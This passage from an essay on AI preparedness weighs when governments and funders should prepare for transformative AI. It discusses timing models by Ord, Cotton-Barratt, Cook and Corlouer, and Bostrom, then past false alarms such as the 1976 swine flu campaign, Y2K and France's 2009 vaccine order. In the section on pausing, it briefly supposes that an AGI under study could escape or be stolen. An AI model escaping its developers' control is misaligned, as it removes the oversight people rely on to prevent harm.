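A small example shows what a government would need to know. Suppose AI arrives in period one with probability p, and otherwise in period two. The right preparation costs 10 units and saves 60, but half of the preparations the government might choose now are the wrong kind and save nothing. By period two, the government will know which kind is right.

A government that waits has no protection if AI arrives in period one. If AI arrives in period two, the government makes the right preparation and gains 50. Waiting is therefore worth 50(1 − p), where p is the probability that AI arrives in period one.

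A government that acts now pays 10 for an even chance of saving 60, an expected net gain of 20. If AI doesn't arrive until period two, which has probability 1 − p, the government can also replace a preparation that turned out to be wrong. It has to do this half the time and gains 50 when it does, which adds 25 on average. Acting now is therefore worth 20 + 25(1 − p).

| Chance that AI arrives in period one | Value of waiting | Value of acting now |
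|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 43.75 |
| 20% | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 25 | 32.5 |

The government should act now if p is above 20%. More generally, if a preparation costs c and saves s, and the government's first choice is right with probability q, it should act now when

p > c(1 − q) / (q(s − c))

The threshold is very sensitive to q. If the government is 90% sure that it knows what to do, it should act on a 2% chance that AI comes early. If it is only 20% sure, it should wait unless that chance is above 80%. Two ministers with the same timeline can therefore disagree about whether to act because one is more confident in the available measures. Some of the dispute over timelines may actually be about how well those measures would work.

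So far we have assumed that preparation works immediately. If it takes a full period to become effective, a government that waits gets nothing, because anything it starts in period two will be ready too late. Acting now is worth 20 if AI is certain to arrive in period two. If AI arrives in period one with probability p, the value falls to 20 − 30p, because the preparation won't be ready by then either. A high chance of early AI therefore becomes a reason not to start, and if p is above two-thirds, the government does better not to spend the money.

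The government might do better still by shortening the lead time. Suppose that spending 2 units now, on drafting a law and recruiting staff who can be called up later, would let it make the right preparation without delay in period two. This option is worth 50(1 − p) − 2, which is more than choosing a preparation now is worth, whatever the value of p.

The example also assumes that knowledge improves whether or not the government acts. But testers may learn how to test AI models mainly by testing them. If so, a government that does nothing in period one will still not know how to test them in period two. Waiting would then be worth only 20(1 − p), and acting now would be better whatever the timeline.

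### Which work to do first

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) examines when people should do different kinds of work against existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent ruin. Ord's main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will matter. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. She couldn't be blamed for failing to foresee this, but she could have relied less on luck by working later.

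Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less if it changes course soon. A person who gets a degree at 22 has longer to use it than one who gets it at 50. Recruiting can compound, and Ord thinks that an hour spent on building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He adds that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

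Some research also has to be done in sequence because each step builds on the one before, so adding researchers at the last moment won't speed it up much. Ord was least certain about this factor. The business examples he knew of suggested that a couple of years of sequential work might be enough.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on setting direction, building skills and growing the field, and leave most research on specific dangers until afterwards. His reasoning is close to the two-period example. Money, influence and trained people have a high q because they can be redirected, whereas research on one imagined design for AI has a low q. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much. He offered no data for these guesses.

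Ord's conclusion assumed that decades remained. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. His decade of groundwork ended in 2024, which leaves a reasonable time for research if his present median of 2038 is right, but only about three years if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027. He also allowed for some early research, since a field may need results to win academic respect or to find out whether a danger is real.

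### Dividing effort between early and late AI

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that only people working now can help if AI comes early, whereas many others will have had the chance to help if it comes late. He compared one extra unit of safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with one aimed at AI arriving in the following 50 years.

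His first model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work then matters ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 years of work as on one that will receive 1,000. The relative value of work on early AI is the product of three ratios: how likely early AI is compared with late AI, how relevant today's work is to each, and how much more total work the late problem will receive.

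Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues for estimates. Their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. So by their estimates, an extra unit of work on early AI was about three times as valuable, even though they thought early AI was much less likely.

His second model makes the opposite assumption about growth, that work attracts more work. A 1% increase in the work done so far is therefore still a 1% increase when AI arrives. The value of extra work on a problem then depends on how much work the problem has already received, not on the total it will eventually receive. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on late AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI in this model.

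The two answers differ because of that assumption about growth, and Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded only that neither kind of work is hundreds of times better than the other, and that people might be neglecting early AI. Even this may be too firm, since multiplying the lowest estimates for the first model gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. Any one colleague may not have given all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

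The first ratio has probably changed most since 2015. Someone who now thinks early and late arrival are equally likely but keeps the other medians gets 15 from the first model and 3 from the second, so both favour early AI. But far more people work on AI safety today, and most of them are not planning for 2070, so the other medians are out of date too.

Cotton-Barratt also argued that if early AI had a 1% chance of arriving and didn't, people would look back and think the chance had been practically zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on work that will very probably seem pointless afterwards. He thought this put people off working on early AI more than the vividness of the scenario attracted them. He also worried that a large and confident effort on early AI could make it harder to get attention for late AI if the early date passed.

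### How fast to spend money

A funder also has reason to wait because unspent money can grow. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all philanthropic money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder buys research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Both purchases have diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending on research makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast. That stock decays slowly, but half of the influence is gone in less than three years.

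The funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. That chance follows an S-shaped curve as research and influence accumulate, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The best average share of the fund to spend each year until 2030 depends on the median date for AGI and on how hard the safety problem is.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
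|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The community of funders was spending at most 3% a year, less than in any of these cases. A shorter timeline always means faster spending, but a harder problem can mean faster or slower spending. If the problem is hard and AGI is near, the funder has to spend quickly to have any chance of reaching the steep part of the curve. If AGI is far off, the funder can save and reach it later.

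These percentages are less precise than they look. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admits to having thought about some of them for no more than five minutes. It also leaves out safety research that other people pay for. Cook and Corlouer consider this omission the model's greatest weakness, especially for long timelines. If academics or AI companies would have done the research anyway, spending early achieves less.

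Cook and Corlouer assumed that unspent money was growing at 20% a year and would grow more slowly later. That assumption failed less than three weeks after they published, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. More than half of the wealth in their estimate was his. The collapse strengthens the case for having spent sooner, since money a donor still holds can disappear. But it also left less to spend, and in the model a smaller fund should spend a smaller share.

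Spending at the wrong speed matters less than one might expect. With a problem of medium difficulty and a median AGI arrival date of 2040, the best schedule did 15% better than spending a steady 4% a year. With a hard problem and a median of 2050, it did less than 2% better. The gain was largest, at nearly 40%, when the problem was of medium difficulty and AGI was near.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to estimate the value of a better forecast. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the wrong timeline could improve the result by about 20 to 40% by switching to the other. It is unclear which error is worse. In his summary, the gain is larger for a funder wrongly sure of the medium timeline, but in his wider set of results it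 is larger for one wrongly sure of the short timeline.

Small changes in confidence in the short timeline, such as from 40% to 60%, made very little difference to how effective the spending was. If that is right, funders have little reason to revise their budgets each time forecasts move by a few months, and should worry more about being too certain.

### Projects that take five years to pay off

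People who expect AI soon often give up plans that will take years to produce anything. Ord argues in a 2026 essay for Forethought that they do this too readily. His 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years away, and he puts only about a one-in-five chance on the next five years.

He applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect, including a year or more after publication for people to read it. If AI arrives first, the book is useless. The chance of that is one in five, so the project keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later.

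The same reasoning applies to starting a research field or an organisation, doing a PhD, changing career, training students and rising through a government department. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

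His examples come from his own life. Giving What We Can, the charity pledge organisation that he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009, has more than 10,000 members. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, but he has since met many people who say the book led them to work on the largest risks. These examples show well how slow work can compound, but they are weak evidence about what to start now, because both projects succeeded and transformative AI did not arrive while they were under way.

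The 80% depends on his timeline. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reports it, has a median of 2030, so a book that took effect in 2031 would keep less than half of its value. It would also need to beat the author's next-best option, which may have become more attractive, by more than two to one. Ord accepts that direct work on AI safety and governance is more valuable today because the field is more neglected now than it will be later. He says this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

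A field can prepare for both early and late arrival more easily than one person can. A researcher has to choose between a PhD and a job at a testing agency, but a funder can support some of each. Kokotajlo's figures, broken down by American presidential term, give a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts arrives in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Ord points out that planning only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two-thirds of the distribution. He thinks the people already working on AI risk probably do too little of the work that is slow to produce results.

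### When preparing means slowing AI down

Some people want to slow or pause AI development to gain time for safety research. This would also delay the benefits of AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and supposes that a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could cure ageing.

He first considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, their chance of dying each year would stay as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's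 lives, the limit would be 33%.

In the more useful version, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay depends on the initial risk and on the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk at start | 20% risk at start | 50% risk at start | 80% risk at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
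| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when risks are high and research reduces them steadily but not quickly. Waiting is pointless when research is slow, and it soon becomes unnecessary when research is very fast.

The logic is that each year of waiting lowers the risk of a disastrous launch but lets some people die who might have lived for centuries. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it, and g the rate at which research reduces the risk. On Bostrom's assumptions, the launch should take place once the risk has fallen to

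(m₀ − m₁) / (g + m₀)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this comes to about 19%. If the risk started at 20%, a short delay would be enough to bring it down to 19%.

However, the model overstates the cost of a short delay because it turns a 40-year life expectancy into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. Among eight billion people, that would be 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. With that rate in the formula, the acceptable risk falls from 19% to about 6%, and the best delay in the 20% case rises from eight months to about eleven years. Death rates would climb as today's population aged, so on his other assumptions the best delay is probably somewhat shorter than that.

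An even larger assumption is that only people now alive matter. Bostrom adopts it openly and leaves the alternative for another paper. He notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays can be best for someone who also counts future generations, if the delays reduce existential risk. Most people would probably mind the end of humanity for reasons beyond their own lifespan, and even a modest concern for their descendants would lengthen the best delay.

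Bostrom reviews earlier models, including one from 2024 in which the economist Charles Jones works out how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. People who already have most of what they want should stop sooner, but a society should accept much more risk if the AI also reduces deaths from ordinary causes. In earlier work with Robert Hall, Jones argued that richer societies will spend a larger share of their income on staying alive, so a richer world might also pay more for AI safety than today's does.

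*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers when to slow down by separating the time before AGI exists from the time between building it and releasing it widely. Bostrom supposes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers can study the real system. In his scenarios, it removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, then slows to 5 or 10% and eventually to 2%. If AGI is five years away and safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until then, a world that starts with a 20% risk should pause for about nine months after AGI exists, and one that starts with a 50% risk should pause for about 16 months.

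On these numbers, a pause today is the wrong preparation, because each month of it would lose as many lives as a month of a later pause and improve safety less. In some scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI faster and pause then. Bostrom also warns of a loss of credibility if a pause comes too early, or if people call for one but are ignored and no catastrophe follows. He allows that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research.

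This result depends on the jump in research speed, which Bostrom assumes. He may well be right that people learn more from a real system than from its predecessors. But the model assumes the danger begins at launch, and an AGI that its developers are still studying could already be dangerous if somebody stole it or it escaped. A late pause also requires developers to be able to stop. Bostrom thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead, so it would lose its lead if it paused alone for 16 months. A pause that long would require companies or governments to negotiate an agreement beforehand.

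In a further version of Bostrom's model, people don't know how dangerous the system is, and they decide whether to launch after seeing the results of safety tests. In the scenario with AGI five years away and 5% progress, adding tests raises the average delay from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, good results let people launch about two years sooner, at slightly higher risk. Expected value rises in all eight scenarios he considers, but only because people are willing and able to act on the results. Testers and the authority to stop a launch would have to be in place before the system was ready, so even people who want to wait before pausing would need to prepare these in advance.

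## Past alarms about other threats: reviews and case histories

The cost-loss rule and the timing models both require a probability that the feared event will happen. One way to estimate it is to check how many earlier warnings about other dangers were mistaken.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of cases in which authorities had ignored early warnings. Its editors also asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched for such examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which the agency published in 2013.

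Researchers searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of works.

A case counted as a real false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and acted against it, with a ban, a warning label or some other binding measure, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. This definition is narrower than a warning followed by no event, and it comes from an earlier journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Only four of the 88 cases met this definition.

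| How Hansen and Tickner classed the case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

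Some of the rejections are easy to accept, since the critics' lists included global warming and the hole in the ozone layer. Others depend heavily on the test used. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell. Hansen and Tickner exclude the case because no government acted on the warning. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but the case is a good example of the harm a mistaken warning can do without leading to regulation, and most warnings about AI haven't led to regulation either.

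The 32 unsettled cases matter even more. If all of them proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. If we count only the 28 real risks and the 4 false alarms, one case in eight was a false alarm.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria could label a risk as real without any demonstrated harm. He complained that in the dioxin case the reviewers had treated an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence of danger. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the whole list so that others could try.

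Hansen and Tickner drew their cases from complaints that the authorities had overreacted. One would expect such a list to contain plenty of false alarms, so it is striking that so many of the complaints were wrong or premature. But they also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. Their count can't support that comparison, because they never made a matching search for missed dangers.

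They also suggest that false alarms were rare because weak alarms seldom become law. Regulators tend to demand a lot of evidence before they act, and court challenges and procedural rules slow them further. The low rate of false alarms is therefore a poor guide to what the rate would be if governments acted sooner and on thinner evidence, as people with short AI timelines want them to do.

The four false alarms have little in common. In 1977 American regulators required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism appears not to matter in humans. Regulators also delayed approving irradiated food for about twenty years, although reviews found it safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to destroy much of the harvest.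 The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before. The fourth was the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976.

The last two resemble preparation for transformative AI more than the first two do, because officials had to make decisions before the event they were preparing for. Two cases can't give a base rate, and neither can the three histories that follow. People remember these cases because they became notorious, so they are more useful for seeing how preparation goes wrong than for estimating how often it does.

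### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. David Sencer, then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, and Donald Millar, who helped him run the vaccination programme, give their account in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). Tests showed that the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. The head of the government's infectious disease institute at the time recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that doctors reported mild illness, apart from one or two deaths.

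There were reasons to expect worse. Many scientists thought that flu pandemics occurred roughly every 11 years, and the last had been in 1968. People under 50 had no antibodies to the new strain. For once there was also time to make a vaccine before the next flu season, but manufacturers had to begin quickly, because they grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters after finishing that year's batch.

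On 13 March Sencer's agency proposed that the government buy enough vaccine for the whole population and help the states to administer it. In its memo, the agency argued that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". This argument follows the cost-loss rule, and the figures support it. According to Hansen and Tickner, the 1968 pandemic caused $3.9 billion in economic losses and about 33,000 deaths in the United States, while the 1957 pandemic caused $7 billion in losses and about 70,000 deaths. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million. If vaccination prevented half the economic loss from a pandemic like that of 1968, this spending would be worthwhile at any probability of a pandemic above about 7%. Almost every expert Sencer heard from thought a pandemic less likely than not, but a probability below 50% can still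 be well above 7%.

Ford announced the programme on 24 March. Over the next few months, the evidence for a pandemic weakened. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. By the end of July, nobody in the world had reported a case for six months.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which a later health secretary, Joseph Califano, requested to inform his own decisions, describes a meeting that month at which Ford asked whether anything had changed. The department's senior health official, Theodore Cooper, told him that a pandemic was still "possible", with a probability that was "unknown". This was true, but most specialists felt that the odds were falling every week. Without an estimate that he could see falling, Ford had no reason to stop. A government that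 prepares because of warnings that AI "could" cause a catastrophe likewise has no way to tell when it should do less.

The programme nearly collapsed anyway. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers wouldn't deliver vaccine without cover. Congress was slow to help them until early August, when an unknown disease began killing men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Laboratories ruled out swine flu within days, but the scare still pushed Congress to act. On 12 August Ford signed a law under which injured people would sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers.

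Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after receiving their injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Nine states suspended the programme, although investigators found no link between the deaths and the vaccine. Millar then explained that 10 to 12 people in every 100,000 aged 70 to 74 die each day anyway. Neustadt and Fineberg say he should have published that figure beforehand, because with millions of people being vaccinated, some were bound to die soon afterwards by coincidence.

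The next scare was justified. In November, doctors in Minnesota began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, in people who had received the vaccine. Federal officials suspended the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received it, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Only one person, in Missouri, had caught swine flu that autumn.

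*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) reports that 1,098 people across the country developed the syndrome from October to January, and that 532 of them had recently had the vaccine. The paper puts the extra risk for adults at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies about 400 extra cases among 40 million vaccinated people. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about one in two million, or roughly 20 deaths. Sencer and Millar still considered a causal link unclear in 2006, but a National Academies committee had already concluded that the evidence favoured one.

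These deaths are few compared with those in a pandemic. Even a 1% chance of a repeat of the 1968 pandemic would mean 330 expected deaths, though vaccinating a fifth of the population would prevent only some of them. By December the chance had probably fallen well below 1%, and the government was right to stop vaccinating.

The financial cost roughly doubled after the programme ended. Federal agencies had spent over $100 million, and the states about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and Hansen and Tickner estimate that compensation and legal costs added about $100 million.

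Neustadt and Fineberg didn't object to making the vaccine, but in their closing chapter, *Reflections*, they argue that Sencer should have separated the decision to make it from the decision to use it. The manufacturers needed an answer within about two weeks, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject 200 million people. By putting both decisions in one memo with one deadline, Sencer hurried his superiors into a decision that could have waited for months and gave them no occasion to reconsider it. An adviser once asked him, in effect, what evidence would make the government change course, and Neustadt and Fineberg think every such programme should begin by answering that question.

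They would have made the vaccine at once but injected it only after a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Apart from its cost, making the vaccine is reversible, whereas injecting it isn't. One of Sencer's advisers had suggested stockpiling at the March meeting. Sencer and a few others discussed the idea during a break and rejected it because they thought the virus would spread faster than anyone could distribute the vaccine. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks.

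The disagreement was about lead time. State officials who had been sceptical of the programme later claimed they could have planned it and vaccinated people within two months of a second outbreak. The actual programme took eleven weeks to reach a fifth of the population, which seems to support Sencer. But it ran while the disease was not spreading, and people would presumably have queued for the vaccine if their neighbours had been dying. Neither side could prove its case, because nobody had tested how quickly the states could work in an emergency.

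For AI, the same separation would mean recruiting testers, drafting a law and building secure facilities now, but delaying the most burdensome rules until some agreed event occurred. Choosing that event is difficult. A flu virus makes people ill in one place before it spreads widely, which provides a warning, and *Reflections* accepts that some people would have to die before mass vaccination began. With a dangerous AI system, there might be no such warning, or the first harm might be irreparable.

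The damage to credibility varied by audience. A television reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion, and that it no longer was. Officials, doctors and members of Congress remembered the programme as a fiasco, and Califano replaced Sencer. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small and possibly positive, since millions had heard of flu shots for the first time, but they admitted that nobody had good information.

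Some trust seems to have been easy to win back. In late January 1977 a different flu strain broke out in a Florida nursing home, and the only vaccine against it also contained the swine flu vaccine. In early February Califano held a public meeting of experts, with television cameras present, and then released the vaccine for people at high risk. The newspapers that had attacked the original programme praised the decision and how he made it.

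People still disagree about whether the original decision was a mistake. Sencer and Millar argue that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. Hansen and Tickner count the episode as a false alarm but say that, even with hindsight, the decision isn't obviously wrong given what scientists knew. Neither defence answers Neustadt and Fineberg's criticism that, even if the government was right to prepare in March, it didn't need to commit itself then to everything it did in October.

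### The Y2K computer bug

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, which meant that many computers would read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s people feared that payrolls, power stations and lifts would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies checked millions of lines of code and replaced a lot of equipment, and almost nothing went wrong when the date changed.

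Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, cites estimates of A$12 billion spent in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. These totals are rough, and he suspects the Australian one is too high, because the federal government, which did the work more systematically than most, spent only about A$0.6 billion. He thinks most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. The market research company IDC estimated that exaggerating the problem cost US$70 billion worldwide, as Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald, which is only about a seventh of the upper figure Quiggin cites.

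The failures were mostly trivial. In Australia and New Zealand, the most serious one reported in the first hour was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions minor trouble with a web browser and a more serious failure, a US spy satellite that was out of action for a few days.

The Y2K repairs had either worked or been largely unnecessary. Places that did much less should help show which, and Quiggin's main example is Italy. Italy's Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and worked only on critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but neither country had much trouble. Russia and China also spent little and had few problems.

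Defenders of the spending replied that these countries depended less on computers. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, made this point about Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam. The argument is plausible for the poorest countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He adds that countries with older systems should have suffered more, since old code was supposed to cause the problem.

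A better reply is that Italy benefited from other people's work. If an American software company repaired a program, its Italian customers could install the repaired version. Quiggin answers that this doesn't fit the official story, in which engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He also asks why Australia didn't copy the repairs too, if copying was so easy.

Both answers have some merit. A repaired copy of a standard program would help an Italian bank, but it wouldn't fix software the bank had written itself, so borrowed repairs can hardly explain everything. But countries can't all wait for another to do the work first. Australia might have saved money by waiting for America, but that wouldn't show that America's spending was wasteful. The same problem would arise with AI if one country's safety research protected everyone. Countries that did nothing would come through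 just as well, and people would cite them as proof that the research had been unnecessary.

Small businesses in rich countries are probably better evidence than Italy, because they operated in the same economies as the firms that spent heavily. Many had done little to prepare and reported few problems in January. The US government's final report suggested that small firms had fixed their faults quickly without telling anyone. Over 70% of surveyed companies had experienced Y2K faults before January, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin concludes that the small businesses had successfully followed a policy of "fix on failure", and that most large organisations could have done the same, with thorough checks only for systems that must never stop.

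Quiggin also thinks this was clear by mid-1999. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year by then, so their software was already handling the new dates. Consultants had predicted that 35% of all failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero. That is a little too confident, because accounting software processes future dates early, while a controller in a power station may not. But the early start of the financial year was a real test before the deadline, and organisers who had predicted widespread failures should have revised their plans after such good results.

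Quiggin blames their failure to do so on incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money but heavy blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if something broke. Repairing everything was safe, because a quiet new year would look like success. He notes that the English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily, were the ones that spent heavily.

With AI, some incentives favor too little preparation. A company that delays a product for testing loses sales to its competitors, while other people would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe. Officials and safety staff may still face the one-sided blame that Quiggin describes. His explanation is therefore a reason to expect people to overspend on preparation when they can use someone else's money and take the credit when nothing happens, and to underspend when they must pay for it themselves.

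The cost of Y2K was almost entirely money. Organisations couldn't recover the hours they spent checking code, but their replacement computers were still useful, and within months they closed programmes they had planned to run for years. They could do this because everyone knew when the century would end and disagreed only about what would happen. People preparing for AI disagree about both the timing and the effects, so they won't have a date on which they can agree that the danger has passed.

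Fix on failure is also sensible for AI faults that people can notice and repair, such as a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours, but it doesn't work once thousands of people have copied a stolen model.

Governments learned little from their Y2K spending. Australia's official assessment ran to 17 pages and the American one to about 30, and neither compared costs with benefits. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, still said that the world as we knew it would have ended if work had stopped two years before the deadline. In *Rankin On Thursday*, Rankin (2000) was already arguing six days into the new year that the benefits had exceeded the costs. Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later in *Y2K* and found that hardly anyone had changed their mind. A government could avoid repeating this problem with AI by writing down, before it began a programme, what it expected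 to happen without the programme, and by leaving out a few low-risk areas for comparison.

### France after the 2009 flu pandemic

In 2009 a new H1N1 flu virus spread around the world within months, but the pandemic proved much milder than governments had feared. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, enough to give two each to 47 million people. Regulators then found that one dose was enough for most adults, and most people didn't want the vaccine. Fewer than six million people, under a tenth of the population, received it.

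The government cancelled about 50 million doses in January 2010, so it could reverse part of the preparation even after signing the contracts. The minister of health, Roselyne Bachelot, nevertheless became a symbol of waste, and both houses of parliament held inquiries.

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced similar complaints. Inside Story quotes two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, who blamed its "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". They said that the WHO had earlier dropped the requirement that a pandemic virus be completely novel and cause severe disease, so a mild virus could trigger the plans. Neustadt and Fineberg had wanted a trigger agreed in advance, but such a trigger can fail. The virus met the condition for spread, and governments reacted as though it had also met one for severity. Compute thresholds in AI laws carry a similar risk, because the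 amount of computing that went into a model is only an indirect measure of how dangerous it is.

At the time of the 2009 pandemic, the French state held well over a billion face masks. When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, it had fewer than 120 million surgical masks for adults and no usable reserve of the more protective FFP2 type, and hospitals and care workers ran short. Many people in France decided that Bachelot had been right. They believed later ministers had learned from the mockery of 2010 that it was safer to prepare too little than too much.

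The French Senate's inquiry into the pandemic, which reported in December 2020, put more emphasis on decisions made much closer to the shortage. A 2013 policy change had made employers, including hospitals, responsible for stocking masks for their own staff, and many didn't. In 2018, tests showed that most of the state's remaining masks were unfit for use, and health officials ordered far too few to replace them. If the senators were right, France could have had enough masks in 2020 despite the ridicule of 2010.

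The ridicule may still have mattered, because an official who expects to be mocked for stockpiling supplies has less reason to ask for money to replace them. But budget pressure and confusion about who was responsible could have caused the same shortage without it, and we can't know what would have happened if the vaccination campaign had been more popular. The case makes it plausible that one false alarm can weaken defences against the next danger, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or how large the effect is.

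The masks also wore out, which is easy to overlook when the argument is about credibility. Someone had to keep paying to replace them through years when nobody needed them. A team of AI testers would need the same upkeep, since its members would leave and its methods would go out of date. A government that built one in a hurry in 2026 and then lost interest could have an agency with few testers and outdated methods by 2035.

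## Experiments and field studies on whether false alarms reduce trust

Psychologists and disaster researchers have both looked for a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones came to nothing. We can't measure how much trust a false alarm destroys from case histories like those of the French masks and the 1976 vaccinations. Psychologists can get closer with experiments in which they choose how many alarms are false. Disaster researchers can compare places using American tornado warnings, because about three in four are false alarms and the proportion varies from county to county.

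### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the best-known early experiments, described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive a painful electric shock at a set time, let them watch the clock, and then cancelled the shock. When he threatened them again, their heart rate and skin conductance showed less fear. The drop was larger if the first threat had seemed very likely, or if the second threat closely resembled the first. Nobody in the basic experiment could avoid the shock, so the results measured fear rather than readiness to act.

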